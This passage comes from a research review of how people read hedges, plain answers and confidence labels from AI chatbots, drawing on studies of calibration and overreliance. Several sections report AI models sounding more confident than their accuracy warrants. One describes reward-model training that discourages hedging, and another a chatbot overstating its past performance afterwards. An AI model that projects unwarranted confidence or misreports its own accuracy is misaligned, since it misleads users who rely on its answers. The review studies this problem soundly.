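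Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a similar test on nine models. Each model received 100 simulated predictions of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and chose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but they did not reliably pick a more likely-sounding phrase when the probability was higher. Giving the models the probability directly did not solve the problem. They were even worse at describing how firm an estimate was, for example whether a 75% chance rested on the equivalent of 50 cases or 950.

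That study uses "miscalibrated" in an unusual sense. Its score measures whether a model keeps its own phrases in order, and it also drops if the model never uses some of them. The study did not compare the phrases with what readers understand by them. Six of the nine models were small open ones, and only GPT-5.4 was close to the frontier.

### Do hedges follow the model's confidence?

A model could use "perhaps" in a way no human would and still be informative, as long as it used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, they put the model's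 confidence at 80%. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which the model had used a given hedge, such as "I think".

For most models, the average was a decent guide to new questions of the same kind but a worse guide to questions of another kind. GPT-5's typical error rose from 11 points on the same kind of question to 26 on another kind, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 8 to 12. A reader who learns from a week of history questions how sure GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" may have to learn this again for medical questions.

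The models also drew few distinctions among their hedges. The difference between hedging and not hedging was mainly what carried over from one set of questions to another. Liu and Cohan measured how similarly each model ranked phrases across sets of questions, with a correlation of 1 meaning an identical order. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86 when they counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, but 0.39 when they left it out. For the open model Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Someone who treats "probably" as weaker than "very likely" may be responding to a difference that means very little in the model's usage.

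Agreement between repeated answers is only a stand-in for confidence, and it doesn't guarantee truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, instead compared how confident a model's answers sounded with how often they were right. They paid online workers to score the confidence of sentences written by GPT-5 and three other models, then trained a small program to predict such scores. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the average gap between how confident the answers sounded and how accurate they were was 48 points. It shrank to 34 when they told the model to hedge if unsure. On an easier set of questions, it shrank from 25 to 21.

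The scores behind that program make readers seem to agree more than they did. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 scores and kept 12,762. Some workers were plainly careless, such as those who gave 100% to a refusal to answer. But the researchers also discarded any score more than one standard deviation from the average for its level of confidence, which removed honest disagreement as well as carelessness. Only 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences had enough scores left for the final test set. The program may predict a typical reading well enough, but it doesn't estimate how far a particular reader might differ from it.

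Some results are more encouraging. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three signals of confidence across 80 models: the wording of the answer, a percentage stated by the model, and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The wording was the best calibrated. Tao and colleagues likewise found that careful prompting could make hedges about as informative as other methods. These findings are compatible with the gaps above, since hedges can beat the alternatives and still be poor. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that hedges will help a reader pick out the errors. If a model said "likely" in every answer and was right 70% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated for readers who hear "likely" as 70%, but the word wouldn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

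### Hearing too little and hearing too much

Suppose a model calls 100 claims "likely" and 80 of them are true, but readers take the word to mean a 65% chance. That is an ordinary reading of "likely", but by the accuracy standard it is 15 percentage points too low. Suppose also that each claim is about whether a certain shop has a part in stock, and that a user will cross town only if the chance is at least 70%. She stays home all 100 times, even though the part is in stock on 80 of those days.

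Now suppose that only 50 of the 100 claims are true. The readers still hear 65%, so they are 15 points too confident. A user who will travel for a 60% chance makes 100 trips and wastes 50 of them. A survey of what people hear in "likely" is therefore not enough to show whether they hear too much or too little certainty, because that also depends on how often the claims are true.

Petridis and colleagues warn that readers may infer too low a probability from a model's hedge. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher risk than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will feel safer than the model's estimate warrants. This assumes that the model uses the word for the same probability in real answers as when asked to define it. The results from Tao and colleagues suggest the opposite danger, that readers may infer too high a probability. GPT-5 mini got only about one SimpleQA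 question in five right, so a gap of 48 points almost has to come from answers that sounded too sure, though some of those answers will have had no hedge.

Readers could misjudge a model's confidence in an answer and still estimate the answer's accuracy better than the model does. If a model assigns 80% confidence to claims that are right only 60% of the time, and readers interpret its hedge as 65%, they underestimate the model's confidence by 15 points. But their estimate is only 5 points above the actual accuracy, compared with 20 points for the model's.

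### The same phrase from an AI and from a person

Fagen-Ulmschneider's contacts assigned numbers to words with no chatbot involved, although the headline presents 65% as what people understand when a chatbot says "likely". The studies that Mosteller and Youtz combined are older than chatbots. Tao and colleagues used AI-written sentences but had no comparison group who thought a person had written them.

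No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to give everyone the same hedged sentence, tell half of them that a person wrote it and half that an AI did, and ask both groups what likelihood it expresses, as a percentage. Many studies have tested whether people trust advice more from a human or a machine, but a reader can trust a source less and still think its hedge meant 70%.

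There are reasons to expect readers to interpret a chatbot's hedges differently from a person's, though they suggest different effects. Tang and colleagues mention that people use these phrases out of politeness as well as doubt. A doctor who says that an operation will "possibly" be necessary may be breaking bad news gently, and a patient who suspects this will infer a higher chance than the word alone suggests. Readers who don't expect tact from software would take a chatbot's "possibly" literally and infer a lower chance. Others might assume that the chatbot has calculated a probability, and so interpret its phrases more precisely than a person's. Regular users who often see "may" in its answers could stop noticing the word.

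The effect might also be small. In Kucharski's quiz, Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, a difference of roughly two points for a phrase at 70%. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need nearly 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also compare the spread of the answers, since readers could give "likely" the same average number whether it came from a chatbot or a doctor, but disagree with one another far more about the chatbot.

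## What do readers conclude from an AI answer with no hedge?

Suppose the chatbot that said ginkgo "may help memory" adds, "The usual dose is 120 mg a day." Because this sentence has no "may", the user could infer that the chatbot is surer about the dose than about the benefit, even though the sentence itself doesn't express any certainty. Grice's questioner similarly infers from "Somewhere in the South of France" that the speaker doesn't know the town.

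### The inference from silence

The inference has two steps. People who are unsure usually say so, so a speaker who doesn't hedge is probably sure. People who are sure are usually right, so her claim is probably true. Either step can fail, because a speaker can be unsure without saying so, or sure and wrong.

A reader who only wants to know whether to accept an answer can skip the speaker's state of mind, which is convenient if the speaker is a chatbot. She needs three numbers: the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong (e), the share of its wrong answers that contain a hedge (w), and the share of its right answers that contain one (r). The chance that an unhedged answer is wrong is then:

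p(wrong | no hedge) = e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose 20% of a speaker's answers are wrong. If she hedges 90% of her wrong answers and 10% of her right ones, only about 3% of her unhedged answers are wrong. If she hedges 20% of both, or never hedges at all, the figure stays at 20% and the listener learns nothing from a missing hedge. How much a listener can infer from a missing hedge therefore depends on how much more often the speaker hedges wrong answers than right ones. People can learn a colleague's hedging habits over several years, but a new user of a chatbot has to assume them.

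### Plain answers from Marvin

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether people treat an AI's plain statements as confident ones. In late 2023 they asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, such as Palau's, with only the opening words of Marvin's reply ("I think it's..."). For each question, they chose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. They saw no answer and were unlikely to know the right one, so they had to decide mostly from the wording.

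Participants relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the reply opened with a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's", and 9.5% of the time when it opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" almost as often as on strengtheners, at 86.3%, and more often than on some mild assurances. Only 64% relied on "I'm fairly certain it's", perhaps because "fairly" draws attention to the remaining doubt. Each participant accounts for four percentage points of the figure for any one phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

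Zhou and colleagues conclude that people interpret a missing hedge as a sign of certainty. But people may also accept what they are told unless they have a reason not to, without inferring how sure the speaker is. If people infer certainty from a missing hedge, they should rely less on plain statements from a system that never hedges than on those from one that hedges often, because a missing hedge carries no information when the system never uses them. If they accept plain statements by default, how often the system hedges shouldn't matter. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant saw Marvin hedge dozens of times. Those hedges also made a missing one easier to notice than it would be with a chatbot that seldom hedges.

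Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, with complete answers and feedback after every choice. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In the calibrated group, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

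For the other two groups, Marvin's wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and calibrated in the last 30. One group got five wrong answers with strengtheners. They made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, so they never caught up with the calibrated group. The other group got five right answers with hedges. They chose correctly only 66% of the time at first, but 98% later. Five overconfident answers seem to have hurt later choices more than five underconfident ones did.

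The paper describes the people who saw the overconfident answers as overreliant, because they relied on 81% of Marvin's strengtheners in the early rounds when only 66% of those answers were right. This seems unfair. If the other 34% were five wrong answers, Marvin used about 15 strengtheners in those rounds, ten of them for right answers. Relying on all 15 would have gained a net five points, while looking them all up would have gained nothing. Without any way to tell right answers from wrong ones, relying on every strengthener was the best strategy. The lower scores in the later rounds are better evidence of harm, because by then the wording was trustworthy and people still didn't make full use of it.

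These groups could learn how much to rely on Marvin's wording because they found out after every round whether he had been right. A user who asks about a dose of ginkgo rarely gets that feedback.

### Confidence in an AI that says nothing about it

People also attribute confidence to an AI that uses no words at all. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. In the basic version, participants watched another agent pick which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent had been. Half the time they believed they were watching another person, and half the time a robot or a computer algorithm. The same formulas or records generated the choices and response times for both,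 so only the description of the agent differed. The table shows the average ratings from the five experiments that compared a person with a machine in this way.

| Task | Description of the machine | Confidence attributed to machine | Confidence attributed to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, human-like behaviour | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern, faster and more uniform behaviour | Robot | 64 | 52 |
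| Faint pattern, faster and more uniform behaviour | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more (or fewer) people | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion a face displays | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

Participants used several cues besides the description to judge how confident an agent was. They rated it as more confident when it responded quickly. They also gave higher ratings on easier trials, but only if the agent got them right, which is roughly how people's own confidence behaves. With the two countries, where participants may not have known the answer themselves, speed still affected the ratings, but correctness had no significant effect.

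Participants also judged an algorithm's confidence by how competent they thought it was. In the final experiment, they first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants rated the one with the better history as more confident, by 59 to 55. That could explain why the machine had no advantage at reading emotions, which people may not expect machines to do well.

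This finding reverses the inference from silence, in which a reader notices that a hedge is missing, concludes that the speaker is sure, and then concludes that the claim is probably right. The participants started from the belief that the algorithm was usually right and concluded that it was sure. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that beliefs about accuracy and confidence can reinforce each other. A reader who thinks a chatbot is competent may read confidence into its plain answers and then treat that confidence as a further reason to believe them. Her opinion of the chatbot may well be too high to begin with. UC Irvine (2025) reports research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers.

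In one of the experiments, participants made their own choice about the pattern and could then change it after seeing the choice of an adviser, either an algorithm or a person. They changed it in about 30% of disagreements, more often for the algorithm than for the person. But they didn't rate the adviser's confidence after each piece of advice, so they may have followed the algorithm more often simply because they thought it was better at spotting patterns.

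The agents only made choices, and no participant read text from a chatbot. The task with the countries is the most similar to asking a chatbot a factual question, and the gap there was only four points and barely significant. The gap also shrank in the first four experiments as people saw more of the agents' choices. Of the cues, speed seems the most likely to mislead chatbot users, because a person who answers a hard question instantly usually knows the answer, while a chatbot can produce a wrong answer as quickly as a right one.

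### How often unhedged answers are wrong

Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice exam questions. Only about 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a strengthener when the prompt didn't ask for one. Training may be part of the reason, because developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers according to what human raters tend to prefer. An open reward model that the researchers examined gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. A chatbot trained to score well with it would learn to leave out hedges even when it was likely to be wrong. The human raters whose preferences it was trained on showed much less bias against hedges, which appeared in 4.5% of the texts they chose and 5.0% of those they rejected.

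In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in May 2026: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

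Across both kinds of question, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 579 | 390 | 40% |
| Hedge | 72 | 128 | 64% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44% |

A reader who trusts every unhedged answer accepts 969 answers, of which 390 (40%) are wrong. Someone who knew only the overall record would expect 44% of answers to be wrong, so the missing hedge should lower her estimate by four percentage points. The models hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A missing hedge is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but far too weak to justify reading "The answer is Lima" as "I'm certain it's Lima".

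Under the scoring rules of Marvin's game, the reader who trusts only unhedged answers would finish with 189 points and a reader who trusts everything would finish with 133, so paying attention to hedges does help. But if a wrong answer lost two points instead of one, trusting only the unhedged answers would leave her with −201 points, and she would do better to look everything up. She would break even if a wrong answer lost about one and a half times as many points as a right one gained. For many questions about medicines or money, the harm from a wrong answer exceeds the benefit of a right one by far more than that.

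The models hedged their wrong answers about as often when the question lacked a key detail (27%) as when it was complete (22%), and the difference is within the range of chance. Unhedged answers were wrong about 49% of the time when the question was incomplete and about 35% of the time when it was complete. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing the model had assumed. This matters for ordinary users, who know which chief they have in mind and may not notice that they left out the name.

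These error rates don't describe chatbots in general. All the models were open, and the three that can reason at length before answering used their lowest reasoning setting. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. Many questions came from an adversarial set or from tests of clinical knowledge, and 14 of them referred to answer options that the models weren't given. On ordinary trivia questions in their full form, the models were wrong only 18% of the time.

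The coding of hedges is also open to question. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained a mild hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately about the wording at first. After rereading the definitions and scoring it again, they agreed perfectly on the answers both had scored. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron left 83% unhedged.

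A more accurate model would make unhedged statements safer to trust, even if its hedging were no better. If a model got 5% of its answers wrong and hedged at the same rates as these five, about 4.3% of its unhedged answers would be wrong. A reader who trusted those answers would seldom be misled, but mainly because the model is usually right, since the absence of a hedge would barely lower the chance of error. The remaining errors could be harder to catch because she would have little reason to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes this worry, that AI tools may be making things up less often while still giving wrong answers in polished, highly confident language.

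When an answer has no hedge, users can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. Cash, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, recommends this for important questions, but the results he describes show that a chatbot's estimate can be far off. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches in a drawing game. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14.

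### When the AI's advice is wrong

Two sets of experiments from 2026 show how readily people adopt an AI's wrong answers. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that AI models tend to get wrong. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, some were about visual details from films, such as the colour of a team's uniform.

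Without AI, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI advice, they said it 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time, while their average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The results were similar whether people had asked for the advice or the researchers simply displayed it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that financial incentives raised "I don't know" responses to 8% and accuracy to 16%. If the accuracy figures count every question, the AI advice led people to answer when they would otherwise have abstained, and also replaced answers they would have got right by themselves.

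Shaw and Nave call the habit of adopting an AI's answers without much thought "cognitive surrender". In their experiment, 359 participants could consult ChatGPT on reasoning and knowledge questions. They followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They were not accepting everything blindly, since they rejected faulty advice more often than correct advice.

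The headline figures from both studies don't show whether the wrong answers were hedged, so it is unclear whether the results bear on the inference from silence. If the answers had no hedge, the results fit with what people did when Marvin opened with "The answer is". If they were hedged, people adopted them despite a warning, and the inference from silence can't explain why.

Even if no answer was hedged, these comparisons could not show how much the lack of a hedge affected people. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, but the advice provided a specific answer as well as a show of confidence. Someone who didn't know what colour a film team wore might repeat "red" because it was the only suggestion she had. Shaw and Nave compared correct advice with faulty advice, and the blog AI Productivity notes that they did not test whether warnings or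 indications of confidence would have helped.

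## Do hedges change what readers believe and do?

Suppose the chatbot had written, "I'm not sure, but ginkgo seems to help memory." The user could ignore the hedge and buy the supplement as readily as if there were none. She could discount the claim so that her confidence matches how often this chatbot's claims are true when it words them that way. Or she could become equally wary of every hedged answer and reject good advice as often as bad.

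The last two can happen together. If two answers both open with "I'm not sure", those words alone give a reader no more reason to doubt the wrong one than the right one. Hedges can still lead readers to reject more wrong answers than right ones if the AI hedges mostly when it is wrong, or if the hedges prompt readers to check, because checking mainly exposes wrong answers.

### When hedges make users more accurate

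Overreliance and underreliance are both conditional probabilities:

overreliance = p(user accepts the answer | AI is wrong)

underreliance = p(user rejects the answer | AI is right)

A user who accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers and rejects 10 of 100 right ones has an overreliance rate of 60% and an underreliance rate of 10%. A hedge that lowers overreliance may also raise underreliance.

Whether users gain overall depends on how accurate the AI is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, w the fall in agreement with its wrong answers when it hedges, and r the fall in agreement with its right answers. (In the formula for unhedged answers, w and r stood for hedging rates.) Let q be the chance that a user who rejects a wrong answer then gets the right one. Then:

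change in user accuracy = (1 − a)·w·q − a·r

The first term is the gain from wrong answers that users now reject and replace with right ones. The second is the loss from right answers that they now reject. On a yes-or-no question, q is 1, because someone who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with "no". With four options, q can be much lower.

This example uses invented numbers: w = 0.10, r = 0.05 and q = 1. If the AI is right half the time, hedging makes users reject 5 more wrong answers and 2.5 more right ones out of every 100, so their accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they reject only 1 more wrong answer but 4.5 more right ones, so their accuracy falls by 3.5 points. With these numbers, hedging raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time.

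The formula counts every mistake equally, which may not suit the user. Someone asking about a drug dose might think it far worse to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In the 90% case, the hedges would still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Medical answers with and without hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. They chose questions that most people can't answer from memory and that popular search engines don't answer directly. Participants could use any sources they liked, but 114 of them worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". The answers were real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, lightly edited, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

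One group of 104 people saw only plain answers, which opened with "Yes" or "No". In a second group, of 92 people, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third group, of 94 people, half the answers opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

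The table shows the researchers' estimates for each group. The 58% in the last row is how often people without AI gave the same answer as the AI.

| Group | Agreed with AI | Confidence in AI's answers (1–5) | Desire to use the AI (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 81% | 3.95 | 3.25 | 64% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 2.91 | 73% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 3.36 | 68% |
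| No AI | 58% | – | – | 74% |

Readers who saw first-person hedges differed significantly from those who saw plain answers in all four columns. Readers who saw impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from the plain-answer group in any column, though their results differed in the same direction on everything except the desire to use the AI.

People without AI did about as well as the best group with it, because this AI was often wrong. Its plain answers raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% on questions the AI got right, but lowered it from 65% to 33% on questions the AI got wrong. If these effects stayed the same, access to the AI would help once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

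The 33% also means that people agreed with 67% of the wrong plain answers. This overstates how many people the AI misled, because 35% of those without AI gave the same wrong answers. About half of the agreement counted as overreliance would therefore have occurred without the AI.

Hedges also changed where people looked for answers. When the AI hedged in the first person, the share of people who said they based their answer on the AI fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who said they searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, though the rise in searches was smaller and not statistically significant. People also spent about 24 seconds longer on answers with an impersonal hedge than on unhedged answers from the same AI.

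The researchers found no sign that hedges led people to open more of the AI's links. Participants said they had used their own reading of the links for about two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant said they accepted an answer if a link's title agreed with it.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI used them. Most said it could not answer the question, for example because it found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability, trying to seem human, or following a rule about medical advice. Readers who explain a hedge in one of these last three ways have little reason to doubt the particular answer it comes with.

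### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect for one kind of hedge and a non-significant effect for the other do not show that the two differ. When they compared the two groups directly, the only significant difference was that people had less desire to use the AI after first-person hedges.

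Comparing hedged and plain answers within each group even reverses the order, with impersonal hedges lowering agreement more. Agreement fell from 79% to 73% when the AI hedged in the first person, which was not a significant drop, and from 85% to 71% when it hedged impersonally, which was significant. The researchers also reported people's accuracy separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the questions had only two possible answers, these figures give actual values of w and r, with q equal to 1.

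| | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| User correct when AI was right (plain → hedged) | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| User correct when AI was wrong (plain → hedged) | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |
| Fall in agreement with right answers (r) | 3.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Fall in agreement with wrong answers (w) | 8.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Change in accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
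| Change in accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

The last two rows use w and r in the formula to estimate what happens when an AI goes from hedging none of its answers to hedging all of them. By this estimate, first-person hedges help when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges help only when it is right less than about 57% of the time. The last row also assumes that people would react to hedges from a good AI as they did to hedges from a poor one. The exact values deserve little weight, because the split by correctness was exploratory and the overall effect of first-person hedges within the group could be due to chance.

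Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The hedges were random, so readers can't have learned from them which answers were wrong. They must have used their own knowledge or checked.

The two comparisons of first-person and impersonal hedges may be compatible. First-person hedges could make people more careful with everything the AI tells them, including its plain answers, which would shrink the difference between hedged and plain answers within that group. Two results are consistent with this. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% both for people who had seen impersonal hedges and for those who had seen none. About 21% of the first-person group also attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often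 blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

For human speakers, the first person can have the opposite effect. Marketing research by Oba and Berger, on which Kim and colleagues modelled their hedges, found "I feel like" more persuasive than "It feels like". But speakers use "I feel like" to give an opinion and "I'm not sure" to admit that they don't know something. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person engages readers more, which could strengthen either message.

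Unlike the trivia game with Marvin, the same experiment allows a rough test of whether plain answers are more convincing from an AI that often hedges than from one that never does. People agreed with 81% of the answers from the AI that never hedged, 85% of the plain answers from the AI that used impersonal hedges, and 79% of the plain answers from the AI that used first-person hedges. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so there is little sign that hedging some answers makes the others more convincing.

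### What readers think the AI knows

Someone can agree with an answer while thinking it only slightly more likely than the alternative, so agreement doesn't show how strongly they believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief by asking people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was right. They compared those estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

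In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now superseded, with the models' usual explanations. The models' confidence predicted their accuracy better than people's estimates did, a difference the researchers call the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

There was also a *discrimination gap*, meaning that the models were better than people at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one about 75–78% of the time, while people were more confident in it only about 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore carried useful information about which of their answers were wrong, but their usual explanations conveyed very little of it.

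In the second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close equivalents. They showed 179 people long explanations, short ones, and ones with no reasoning. For all three models, people's estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence. This is strong evidence that readers take hedges into account when they judge whether an answer is right.

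But people also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation from GPT-3.5 was typically 115 words, so readers weigh a hedge at the start against a lot of fluent reasoning. This may be why hedges had such different effects in other experiments. People rarely relied on Marvin's hedged replies, of which they saw only the opening words. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where each hedge came with a full explanation and links, people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers.

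Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an AI that hedges only when it is unsure. They kept only the cases from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed, though people's estimates generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. They tuned the cut-offs for low and high confidence on the same data, which could exaggerate the improvement, but they report that other cut-offs made little difference.

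On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers, and matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not make those answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on those questions.

These figures give a rough value for q. The AI was wrong on 61% of the questions where people overruled it, and people were right on 33% of them, so someone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one about 54% of the time (0.33 ÷ 0.61). If the AI is right half the time and w and r keep their invented values from before, a q of 0.54 cuts the accuracy gain from 2.5 points to 0.2. Someone who never studied physics can learn from a hedge that an answer about colliding carts is doubtful, but she still has to choose among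 three other options.

### Confidence shown in the interface

A chatbot can hedge in the wording of its answer, and its interface can also show confidence beside the text as a label, percentage, colour or diagram. These indicators can be more precise than "I'm not sure", but readers have to work out what they measure.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people understand confidence labels in very different ways. They interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with labels such as "85%". If an answer about ginkgo made 20 statements and carried that label, some interviewees would have taken it to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being correct. Others would have concluded that 17 statements were accurate, or that 17 came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer,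 so she didn't need to. Several interviewees switched between meanings during the interview.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online. One of the least common methods was asking the AI how confident it was. Yet 79% thought it important to know when an AI was unsure about health or medical advice. People may want this information but not think to ask for it, or they may doubt that the AI's reply would be useful.

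The experiment had 5,151 participants, far more than the others. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence in one of four forms: a label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer itself, next to source icons. The low-confidence sentence for the plant warned that few sources gave the same instructions, so the sentence form was close to a hedge.

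People rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones at 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. The difference is statistically reliable in such a large sample, but it is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much (also 3.77 and 3.62). The effect of confidence did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right or on which of the four forms people saw.

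The researchers then revealed whether the answer had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while whether the answer was right had a very large one. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows that a dose is wrong doesn't need a label estimating how likely it is to be wrong. The result also matters little for most chatbot users, who are rarely told whether an answer was right.

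High confidence did have one effect after the reveal: trust fell by an average of 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence, compared with 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly. But high confidence had also made people view the chatbot more favourably beforehand, so the larger drop may partly reflect a higher starting point. That may not be the whole explanation, because the size of the difference depended slightly on whether the answer had been right.

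### Marking words, steps or whole answers

An uncertainty indicator can apply to the whole answer or mark only the doubtful parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in a study of 192 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions much like those used by Kim and colleagues. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong.

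One group saw no uncertainty indicator, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The researchers call this relation-level uncertainty. The fourth group saw individual words shaded in red, darker where the model's uncertainty about the word choice was higher.

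| Indicator | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Relations | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Words | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points for right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because the unshaded words looked certain by contrast. The shading may also have marked the wrong things, because a model can be uncertain whether to write "doctor" or "physician" without being uncertain about the fact. With the single score, people agreed with the AI less often when it was right and slightly more often when it was wrong, but this pattern could be chance. The paper also gives two slightly different sets of figures for agreement, which is another reason to be cautious about small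 differences.

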